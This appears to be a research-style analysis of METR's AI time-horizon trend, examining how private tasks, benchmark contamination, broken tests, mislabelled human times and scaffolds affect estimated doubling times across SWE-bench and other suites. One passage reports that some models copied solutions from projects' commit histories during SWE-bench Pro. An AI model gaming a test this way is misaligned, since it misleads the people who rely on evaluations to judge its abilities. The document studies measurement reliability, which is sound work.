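All four figures were calculated for this report. Removing the public tasks lengthens the doubling time by about 11% in both rows. The two figures for all tasks are close to METR's fits, which gave 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

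GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon comes from METR's January table, while both Opus 4.6 values date from after the March correction to the curve fitting. METR's old method tended to underestimate weak models' horizons, so the corrected GPT-4 value is probably a little higher. If it were 10% higher, the two doubling times would be 140 and 156 days. The private-only doubling time also assumes that GPT-4's horizon stays the same without the public tasks. If it were 10% shorter without them, the private-only doubling time would be 149 days.

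Using only two points exaggerates the effect of privacy, because the newest model sets one end of the line and is also the only one whose time horizon changed much. With a least-squares line through 12 evenly spaced models, a 40% drop in the newest model's horizon alone would lengthen the doubling time from 138 days to about 144 (own calculation).

Leaving out the public tasks changes the doubling time less than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon does, which reflects the luck of which tasks are in the suite. The doubling time falls from 165 days to 104 as the end of the GPT-4 line moves from the bottom of the model's 95% interval, 5 hours, to the top, 66 hours. The comparison holds even if METR also corrects for noise in the human times, which lowers the private-only horizon further, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

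The comparison puts some limit on how much of the recent acceleration the published tasks can explain. Inflation would have had to grow about 25-fold over two years to explain all of it, but including METR's published tasks lengthens the Opus 4.6 horizon only 1.7-fold, and most other horizons by much less. Leaks among the remaining tasks could add to this, but to explain all of the acceleration they would have to inflate horizons far more than the ones METR removed.

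### What a private label can't rule out

A task labeled private is private only as far as METR knows. As abstractapplic pointed out, a contributor could have reused an idea from a "fully private" task elsewhere and shared a solution, and someone else could then have posted a short summary of it. METR would have had no reliable way to find out.

Kwa and colleagues at METR withheld the content of most tasks so that developers wouldn't train on them, deliberately or by accident. Testing could still expose the tasks, because METR has to send each one to the company running the model. For open-source models, METR uses only hosting providers that can run its private tasks without keeping the data. These precautions make leaks less likely, but nobody can show that none happened.

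A safer approach is to use work too recent for a model to have trained on. Kwa and colleagues did this with six tasks made from recent issues in METR's internal code repository. METR's programmers graded the solutions from 0 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.06, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.24 and o1 0.29 (averages calculated from the task scores). Success rates were roughly what the models' curves on the main suite predicted when task length was measured by how long an outside contractor took. Six tasks can't give a doubling time, but the results show no sign that the models do much worse on recent work than on METR's main suite.

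Lookalike tasks in the training data are harder to rule out. Someone who has never heard of HCAST might write nearly the same exercise and post the answer, and a model trained on it would learn most of what it needs to solve the HCAST version. Whether this should count as contamination is arguable, since a programmer who has solved many similar problems is also faster at the next one, and employers pay for that experience. The overlap becomes a problem for forecasts if the training data resembles METR's tasks much more closely than it resembles other software work.

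Developers could also create that resemblance without seeing the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the HCAST paper describes each task's topic and sorts the tasks by length. During 2025, the horizons of the best models grew from about one hour to four, a range in which TH1 has only 14 tasks. Most of the HCAST tasks around those lengths are hacking contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could generate practice problems on these topics or buy them from a data vendor.

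The essay doesn't claim that developers are deliberately trying to improve their results on METR's chart. They have other reasons to train these skills, which OpenAI has openly targeted in its Codex coding models. The training would have the same effect on the chart whatever the motive.

Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but on none of those that take two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them hacking contests, and the writer suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on hacking for safety reasons. That is possible, but six tasks are weak evidence for it, because a model with a 30% chance of solving each one would still fail all six about 12% of the time (own calculation).

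The essay also says that solving one or two more tasks would lengthen a horizon significantly. If the 14 tasks were equally weighted and evenly spaced over two doublings, each extra task would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 10%, and two would lengthen it by 22% (own calculation). That is enough to change which of two models looks better. But a developer would have to gain seven of the 14 tasks to add a whole doubling, so targeted training would have to work across much of the range to produce the 2025 trend.

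Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this matters. One replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six-year trend and on similar trends in other datasets. Another answered that the early years are weak evidence about the recent rate because the industry has changed so much since then. The first reply defends the long-run trend well, but the second is more relevant to forecasters who use the 89-day or 131-day figure.

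An author of METR's 2025 paper disagreed with parts of the essay but agreed that the small number of tasks and the way METR chose them were among the main reasons people misread time horizons. In the January note that followed, METR said many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

A private-only comparison can't detect training on the topics that the tasks cover, because METR's private tasks share many topics with its public ones. Practice on hacking contests, for example, would raise a model's scores on both sets, so the gap between those scores would stay small. The small gap that METR found for most models is good evidence that they hadn't simply memorized the published solutions, but it can't show whether their horizons would have grown as fast on work that developers weren't training them to do.

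## What happens to the trend on SWE-bench when its flaws are taken into account?

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that METR didn't write, the time horizon seemed to double about every 70 days in 2024, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks. Most of that difference probably comes from inaccurate estimates of how long the easiest tasks take people. Leaked solutions also raise scores on the benchmark, while tests that reject correct answers lower them, so fixing both problems could lengthen or shorten the doubling time.

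### METR's replication

SWE-bench draws its tasks from issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It succeeds only if the changed code passes every test in a set the model never sees. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, and the rest already passed and should still pass. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems in 2024, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

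Contractors also estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

Kwa and colleagues could therefore repeat their analysis using published results for six models from the benchmark's official repository. They replaced each time range with the geometric mean of its two ends, then fitted the same success curves as before, giving less weight to tasks from projects that supply many of them. They estimated a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the paper, listed this result among its robustness checks as "an even faster doubling time, of under 3 months".

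| Model | Announced | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.56 min | 1.18 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.42 min | 0.83 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.17 min | 5.96 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.22 min | 5.91 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 28.98 min | 16.88 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.21 min | 51.21 min |

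GPT-4 1106 and o1 came out 395 days apart. Between them, the horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench, doubling every 73 days, and 4.6-fold on METR's tasks, doubling every 180 days. A least-squares line through all six models gives doubling times of 70 days on SWE-bench and 155 days on METR's tasks (own calculations), so the gap doesn't come from comparing different models.

The two columns differ most for the weakest models. GPT-4's horizon is one-seventh as long on SWE-bench as on METR's tasks, while o1's is slightly longer on SWE-bench.

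### The time labels on the easiest tasks

METR checked the labels by having its own baseliners attempt six of the tasks. Four were a random sample from the group labeled under 15 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9, whereas METR's analysis had used 3.9 minutes for every task in that group. The other two, from the one-to-four-hour group, took between two and three hours and averaged 131.6 minutes, compared with the 120 METR had used. For these tasks, the times METR used were therefore too short by a factor of 8.4 in the under-15-minute group, but only 1.1 in the longer group.

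The likely reason is familiarity with the code. The labels estimate how long a task would take someone who already has a few hours' experience of the project, whereas METR measures its own horizons against newcomers, who have to find their way around a large project however small the fix is. Half an hour spent on this would turn a 4-minute task into a 34-minute one but lengthen a two-hour task by only a quarter, which is roughly the pattern METR found.

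Weak models pass few tasks outside the easiest group, so their horizons depend on the time labels for those tasks. The horizon of o1, the newest model, lies between the typical lengths of the second and third groups, where the labels may be more accurate. The mislabeling therefore greatly understates the horizons of the old models and changes that of o1 less. This makes growth look faster than it was, so the measured doubling time is too short.

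As a rough upper bound, if GPT-4's SWE-bench horizon rises by the full factor of 8.4, to 9.9 minutes, and o1's stays the same, the doubling time goes from 73 days to 167 (own calculation), close to the 180 days on METR's tasks. But nobody timed the tasks labeled 15 minutes to an hour. If these also take longer than their label, o1's horizon should rise too, and the doubling time would be shorter than 167 days. If both horizons rose by the same factor, it would still be 73 days.

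The spread of task lengths gives a second estimate of the doubling time. From the easiest group to the one-to-four-hour group, the labels rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes (4.9 doublings), while the baseliners' times rise from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes (only two doublings). The same improvement in a model therefore counts as about 2.5 times as many doublings when measured by the labels. Multiplying the 70-day doubling time by that ratio gives 173 days (own calculation).

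These estimates agree partly because they rely on the same four tasks, whose times differ by a factor of ten. A standard 95% interval for the tasks' geometric mean time runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. If the mean were 6 minutes, the second method would lengthen the doubling time only to 78 days (own calculation). METR's explanation is plausible, and the correction changes the doubling time in the right direction, but four tasks are too few to establish that it closes the whole gap.

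The 3.9-minute figure is also partly an assumption, because it is the geometric mean of 1 and 15 minutes, and the one-minute lower bound did not come from the annotators. If METR had assumed a lower bound of five minutes, the group would have counted as 8.7 minutes, and the doubling time would have been roughly 90 days even without baseliners' timings (own calculation, assuming the rest of the scale shrinks in proportion).

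The SWE-bench labels estimate how long an engineer who knows the project would take. That is arguably the right unit for predicting when AI can replace such an engineer, and horizons measured in it may really have grown faster. METR's contractors were also many times slower than its maintainers on short issues in METR's own code. But the labels are guesses rather than measured times, so they are poor evidence for a 70-day doubling time even in that unit.

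### Better scaffolds may also have helped

The labels can't explain everything in the table. GPT-4o's horizon was only 7% longer than GPT-4's on METR's tasks but five times longer on SWE-bench. Stretching the scale by a factor of 2.5 would turn that 7% difference into only about 19%.

One possible explanation is the scaffold, the software around the model. METR ran its own tasks itself, but the SWE-bench results came from outside teams' submissions, which used their own scaffolds. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-rebench* that retries, elaborate prompts and multi-agent systems strongly affect SWE-bench scores, and that teams often tune them on SWE-bench tasks. Scaffolds improved during 2024, so they may account for some of the apparent improvement in models. METR's later work used runs by Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models with a standardized method,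 but that work left out o1 and o3 and gave no separate SWE-bench doubling time.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A second team checked every flaw they reported.

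They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the issue. One such problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs, but the model sees a description of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

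The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

An error like this hides more progress at high scores than at low ones. Measuring the effect requires converting scores into time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a way to do this when only an overall score is available. The method assumes a typical success curve, on which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, its estimates were always within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

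With METR's original time labels, a score of 80.9% corresponds to a horizon of about 1.9 hours. If the model passed none of the 82 flawed tasks, excluding them raises its score to 96.8% and its horizon to about 22 hours, more than ten times as long. For a weak model with a score of 22.4%, the same correction lengthens the horizon from 2.7 minutes to 3.7, a factor of only 1.4. Excluding the flawed tasks would therefore make measured growth faster (own calculations, assuming that flawed tasks have the same mix of lengths as the rest).

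The 22-hour estimate isn't credible. About 91% of the tasks are labeled as taking an hour or less, and METR warns that this method can be badly wrong far from a benchmark's median task length. A benchmark of mostly short tasks can't distinguish a 5-hour horizon from a 20-hour one, and a few dozen bad tests are enough to move the estimate across that range.

The assumption that strong models fail the flawed tasks is also doubtful. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. If a model that scored 80.9% had passed 31 of the flawed tasks, it would have scored 89% on the sound ones, and its horizon would be 4.6 hours instead of 22 (own calculation).

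### What the models remembered

One of those 31 tasks came from Django. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. An overstrict test like this can lower the score of a model that has only the issue to work from, and inflate the score of a model that has memorized the original fix.

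OpenAI then looked for memorized solutions more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of an issue and its fix from the task's ID alone. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems in training. It didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, and it tested no older models, so the audit can't show whether contamination was growing.

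Older models probably had much the same access to the source code. Wu and colleagues' counts imply that the original fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff for 74% of the tasks for GPT-4, 70% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude 4. By this measure, exposure was high from the start, since most of the fixes date from before 2023, and then fell slightly as projects rewrote old code.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) recalls that SWE-bench's creators originally played down the risk of contamination because "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date". If models had been relying on memory, they should have done better on older issues. That check needs issues from both before and after a model's training cutoff. Nearly all the leading models in the BenchChecker study other than GPT-4 have cutoffs in 2024 or later, so SWE-bench has almost no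 issues from after their cutoffs.

Some tasks also contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that in 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was already in the issue or its comments. Every model can read that text during the test, whatever its training data, so scores are inflated, but there is no obvious reason for the effect to grow with release date. The same paper cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models could name the right file from memory for up to 76% of tasks. Models also reached up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark, so much of that skill may be educated guessing.

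Models' exposure to SWE-bench could have grown. The benchmark has been public since late 2023, so its tasks and discussions of them have had more time to enter the training data of newer models.

### A rough doubling time on clean tasks

OpenAI's audits, BenchChecker and SWE-rebench don't provide a doubling time for a cleaned set of tasks. But Wu and colleagues list scores by task length before and after removing the tasks they consider contaminated. I converted those scores into the horizons below using METR's method.

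| Model | Score, all 500 tasks | Score, clean tasks | Horizon, all tasks | Horizon, clean tasks | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% of 132 | 2.7 min | 1.4 min | 1.9x |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% of 129 | 13 min | 6.9 min | 1.9x |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 51.8% of 141 | 33 min | 21 min | 1.6x |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% of 174 | 83 min | 65 min | 1.3x |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% of 149 | 58 min | 46 min | 1.3x |

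A least-squares line through the five models gives a doubling time of 184 days on all tasks and 161 days on the clean ones. Removing the suspect tasks makes the estimated growth about 14% faster because it reduces the older models' time horizons by a larger proportion.

Only the change between the two figures is informative, because both use the faulty time labels and the best entry submitted for each model by October 2025. Some older models' entries may have used scaffolds built long after the models were released, which would flatten the trend. GPT-4's clean score is also based on only 17 passes.

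The relative percentages that Wu and colleagues emphasize exaggerate the shift. GPT-4's score fell by 42.5% and GPT-5's by 10.3%, but in percentage points the drops were 9.5 and 7.4. Relative drops would shrink as models improved even if contamination inflated every model's score by the same number of points, because the same drop is a smaller fraction of a higher score.

Every model may do worse on the clean tasks because those tasks are harder. Most are tasks whose fixes later disappeared from the code, perhaps because that part of the project was complicated and kept changing. But if the clean tasks were harder by the same factor for every model, every horizon would fall by the same factor, and the inflation would not drop from 1.9x to 1.3x.

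A more serious objection is that the supposedly clean tasks may not be clean for newer models. Wu and colleagues look for the fix only in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. They acknowledge that this misses fixes a model learned from older versions of the code, as well as leaks through discussions. The SWE-bench dataset also includes the original fix for every task. If newer models have trained on such material, they may remember the clean tasks too, which would narrow the gap between the two groups even if the models relied on memory as much as before. Wu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to better generalization, but their scores can't rule out this other explanation.

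Leaks could also inflate scores most on longer tasks. For all ten of the best entries, removing contaminated tasks lowered success on the one-to-four-hour group by more than 20% in relative terms. Only strong models pass many tasks of that length, so inflated scores there would make measured growth too fast. However, GPT-5 went from passing 14 of 42 tasks in that group to 5 of 21, and two more passes would have erased the drop.

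### Do newer models do worse on fresh tasks?

Testing a model on issues newer than the model avoids hidden leaks. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) names two benchmarks that keep adding such issues, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench. SWE-rebench gathers issues automatically from GitHub and uses a language model to work out how to install each project so that its tests can run.

Badertdinov and colleagues, who built SWE-rebench, ran seven open models five times each, with the same simple scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the fresh tasks. That alone doesn't prove contamination, because an automatic process chose the fresh tasks, and some may be unclear or impossible. The gap matters for the doubling time if it is wider for newer models.

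| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Gap in points (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |

The newer DeepSeek model improved on the old tasks but not on the fresh ones, as we would expect if contamination were growing. If both sets have the same mix of task lengths, the wider gap implies, on METR's typical curve, that inflation in the horizon rose 1.3-fold in three months. At that rate, a true doubling time of 200 days would appear to be 107 days (own calculation).

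But the result depends on which fresh tasks you use. On a batch from January 2025, DeepSeek's score did rise, from 19.1% to 21.7%, and inflation in the horizon grew by only about 4% (own calculation). The January batch is a weaker test because the newer model came out two months later and might have seen some of those issues. For Meta's Llama models, the gap narrowed from the older release to the newer one.

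Two pairs of models with opposite results don't establish a trend. All seven models were also open, and none was the best available at the time, whereas METR's trend line follows the leading models. Badertdinov and colleagues did run OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the fresh tasks, but left it out of the comparison with SWE-bench Verified.

It is hard to calculate a time horizon from SWE-rebench because it has no timed human attempts. It has only a language model's estimate of whether a task would take more than an hour, which matched human labels 81% of the time. Difficulty can also vary between batches. GPT-4.1 scored 31.1% on the January tasks and 26.7% on those from March and April, while most other models scored about the same or better. Without human times for each batch, a shift in difficulty could be mistaken for a change in the models' abilities.

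### The replacement had the same problems

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, and no model it tested could recite a complete fix.

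Within eight months, the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If all the tasks were equally long, that would be 4.3 doublings of the time horizon, or one every 56 days (own calculation, using METR's typical curve). Taken at face value, this doubling time is even shorter than the one METR found on SWE-bench.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks.

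Some tests are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others are so lax that they accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose lax tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI agents' review. Lax tests inflate scores, so removing them would have the opposite effect from removing strict ones.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. This is compatible with OpenAI's two reviews, which put the share at 23% and 25% when tasks with lax tests are left out (our calculation).

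The top score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 passes came from tasks they considered broken. Lax tests can explain at most 69 of those. For the other 36 or more, either the model knew or guessed something that the task didn't specify, or the engineers were too strict (own calculation).

Copying is one possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A model that can find a fix during the test doesn't need to have trained on it. Stronger agents are probably better at finding fixes, so copying would tend to inflate their scores more and make the estimated doubling time too short.

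Total scores don't show how much a cleanup would change the top score. The best model solved 73% of the sound tasks if it passed all 200 tasks that OpenAI's agent review flagged as broken, and 100% if it passed as few of the broken ones as its total allows (own calculation). Results for each task would settle this, and the same results for older models would show how the trend's slope changes.

SWE-bench Pro also has tasks from private code repositories, which models are less likely to have seen. Comparing a model's scores on the public and private tasks would give an idea of how much leaks inflate its public score. To correct the doubling time, someone would have to make the same comparison for several generations of models and time people on both sets of tasks.

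## Do unfamiliar tasks and independently built suites show the same growth?

Unfamiliar tasks and independently built suites show broadly the same growth. AI models have improved about as much on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones, and on most other suites the time horizon doubles every two to six months. But that range is wide enough to include both METR's doubling time since 2023 (131 days) and its much shorter one since 2024 (89 days). Almost every suite also uses public tasks or guesses at how long humans take, so none of them is a clean test of METR's trend.

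### Fresh issues from METR's own code

METR tested models on recent issues from its own code and found no sign that leaked tasks had inflated its horizons. Kwa and colleagues ran GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at least five times on each of six tasks drawn from five issues.

The repository's maintainers graded the results as if a colleague had submitted them. A solution got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed small changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could accept it as is. Maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for outside contractors. Manual grading let METR include work that no automatic test could check.

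Both a maintainer and a contractor had timed four of the six tasks, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The table compares the models' average scores on those four with the success rates that METR's formula predicts from each set of times.

| Model | Horizon on METR's suite | Predicted from contractors' times | Predicted from maintainers' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 13% | 56% | 9% |
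| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 28% | 76% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 34% | 80% | 43% |

I calculated the predictions with β = 0.86, a typical slope for models of that period. They match the results only loosely, since an average grade isn't quite a success rate, but the contractors' times clearly predict the results better than the maintainers' times do. For example, adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models never completed the task in about 30 runs.

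The same data can't test the doubling time. The three models came out within seven months of each other, and nearly all their credit came from two tasks. Converting the scores back into horizons gives a doubling time of about 61 days between GPT-4o and o1. Leaving out one of those two tasks changes it to 114 days, and leaving out the other, to 30 (own calculations).

### Messy tasks

A larger test uses the tasks already in METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a typical benchmark task, and labeled each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the factors it had. The factor closest to unfamiliarity is "novel situation", meaning an unusual constraint or property makes the task much harder or less routine. Others include a limited resource the agent can use up, mistakes it can't undo, an environment that changes by itself, and opponents that exploit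 weak play.

A task's messiness score is how many of the 16 factors it has. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra messiness point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. For a model with a 50% chance of success, that is equivalent to shortening its horizon by about a third (own calculation, again with β = 0.86). If the relationship stayed linear, going from the average score to 9 would lower the success rate by 47 percentage points, leaving that model with almost no chance of success. METR has no tasks that messy, so this is only a rough guide to how much harder real research might be.

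Success has grown by a similar amount on messier and tidier tasks, at least on those that take people less than an hour, where it rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves of the suite between January 2023 and May 2025.

Equal percentage-point gains in success rate can reflect different doubling times. A rise from 10% to 50% takes about 3.7 doublings of the horizon, while a rise from 30% to 70% takes only 2.8 (own calculation, for illustration). Since models start from lower success rates on the messier half of the tasks, their horizons there probably grew at least as fast.

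The researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. That could make those models look especially weak on messy tasks, but it would make growth on those tasks look slower, so it can't explain why the two halves grew at similar rates. A more serious limitation is that very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the comparison is between slightly messy and tidy tasks. It also doesn't isolate novelty from the other 15 factors.

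Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. That would be a fair correction to headlines about what AI can do, but it doesn't affect the growth rate. The messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the low score reflects both messiness and length.

### The same task with its files renamed

Kwa and colleagues also made one task less familiar and timed people on both versions. In the original, the agent searches folders to answer a question such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In the modified version, the folders have random numbers for names, the files have meaningless names like "final", and the question no longer mentions the AR report.

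People took 53 minutes on the modified version, up from 24 on the original. By METR's formula, the longer time should have lowered o1's success rate from 34% to about 21% (own calculation), but it rose to 50%.

The likely reason is the change in the question. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The new version left out the phrase, and o1 searched more broadly. If METR split its hundred or so runs evenly between the two versions, a gap this large would also arise by chance about one time in ten (own calculation).

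The test shows that a change can make a task take people much longer without making it harder for a model, which is a problem for any suite that measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. The result is therefore not evidence that o1 copes well with unfamiliar material.

### Findings published after a model's training cutoff

Another way to make sure that a model hasn't seen the answers is to use results published after its training data ends. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover the findings of published research. Its extended analysis covers 40 tasks, sorted by difficulty and by whether the study was published before or after the model's cutoff. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 100 and are higher when an agent recovers more of a study's claims and adds fewer wrong ones.

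| Difficulty | o4-mini, published before cutoff | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Neither model did consistently better on the older findings. Averaged over the three levels, o4-mini scored 3 points higher on older findings and GPT-5 scored 1 point higher (arithmetic), so there is no sign that the newer model depended more on recall. The estimates are noisy, with error margins of more than 20 points in some groups, and two models are too few to establish a trend. *FIRE-Bench* gives no human times for these groups, so the scores can't be converted into time horizons.

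On SWE-rebench, by contrast, all seven models did worse on fresh software issues. But those issues may also have been harder, whereas *FIRE-Bench* compares tasks of similar difficulty.

### Nine benchmarks from other fields

METR's suite consists almost entirely of software and research tasks. To see whether the trend was specific to them, METR estimated time horizons in July 2025 from nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that others had published. Except for the driving data, the benchmarks in the table consist of public tasks. Their human completion times vary much more in quality than those in METR's suite.

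| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times, supplied with the benchmark |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recorded human attempts |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for failures |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Thomas Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
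| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's typical times: 8, 20 or 40 minutes by difficulty |
| Mock AIME | A 15-question mathematics exam | Estimates based on the 180-minute time limit |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | Contractors' estimates |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance between interventions, at assumed speeds |

In science questions, mathematics and programming, horizons were at least 50 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was near the middle of that range, with a doubling time of about four months since 2024. Among the cases METR singles out, growth was fastest on Mock AIME, where horizons doubled around every three months, and slowest in Tesla's self-driving system, where they doubled about every 20 months.

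Horizon lengths differed much more than growth rates. Horizons for using a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in mathematics and programming, but they grew at a similar rate. That gap amounts to 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling (arithmetic). *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates METR-style horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats them as summaries of one benchmark. These horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the type of task.

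The benchmarks also agree only roughly on the growth rate. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. METR's other benchmarks therefore support rapid exponential growth, but we can't use them to determine whether the doubling time since 2024 is three months or closer to five. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that the suite's task distribution is loosely defined, so other reasonable choices of tasks could give quite different trends.

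The selection of benchmarks may have improved the agreement. METR left out benchmarks where human time hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a nearly meaningless horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. Leaving such benchmarks out is sensible, but it limits the comparison to fields where a time horizon works reasonably well. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields that are about to improve quickly.

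LiveCodeBench is the most useful of the nine for testing contamination because it keeps adding problems. METR used problems published from November 2024 to May 2025. *FIRE-Bench* lists a training cutoff of June 2024 for o4-mini, one of the strongest models in the comparison, which is before any of those problems appeared. Direct recall of published solutions is therefore unlikely to explain o4-mini's score, and the benchmark's doubling time still falls within the two-to-six-month range.

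### Cybersecurity

Three groups have built time-horizon suites for hacking tasks and measured the trend themselves.

| Study | Doubling time | Human times | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | About 5 months | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Five benchmarks, three of them hacking contests |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 291 tasks, drawing on mostly public benchmarks |
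| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months since late 2024 | Over a third measured, the rest estimated by experts | AISI doesn't say whether they are public |

The first came from Sean Peters. The best models had a horizon of six minutes on his tasks, at a time when o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's suite. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed with a reader that his estimates of how long the tasks take humans might explain part of this difference. He based many of them on Cybench, which records the fastest team's time in a contest. If using the fastest time shortened every estimate by the same factor, the doubling time would still be correct.

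Peters (2025) later noted in *Extending cyber task horizons* that all the longer tasks came from hacking contests. The strongest models' horizons therefore depended on a single type of task, which is another weakness that could affect the slope.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, used better data on how long tasks take humans and covered models released over a longer period. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the best models Lyptus tested had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Both were above the overall trend line and the steeper one fitted to models released since 2024.

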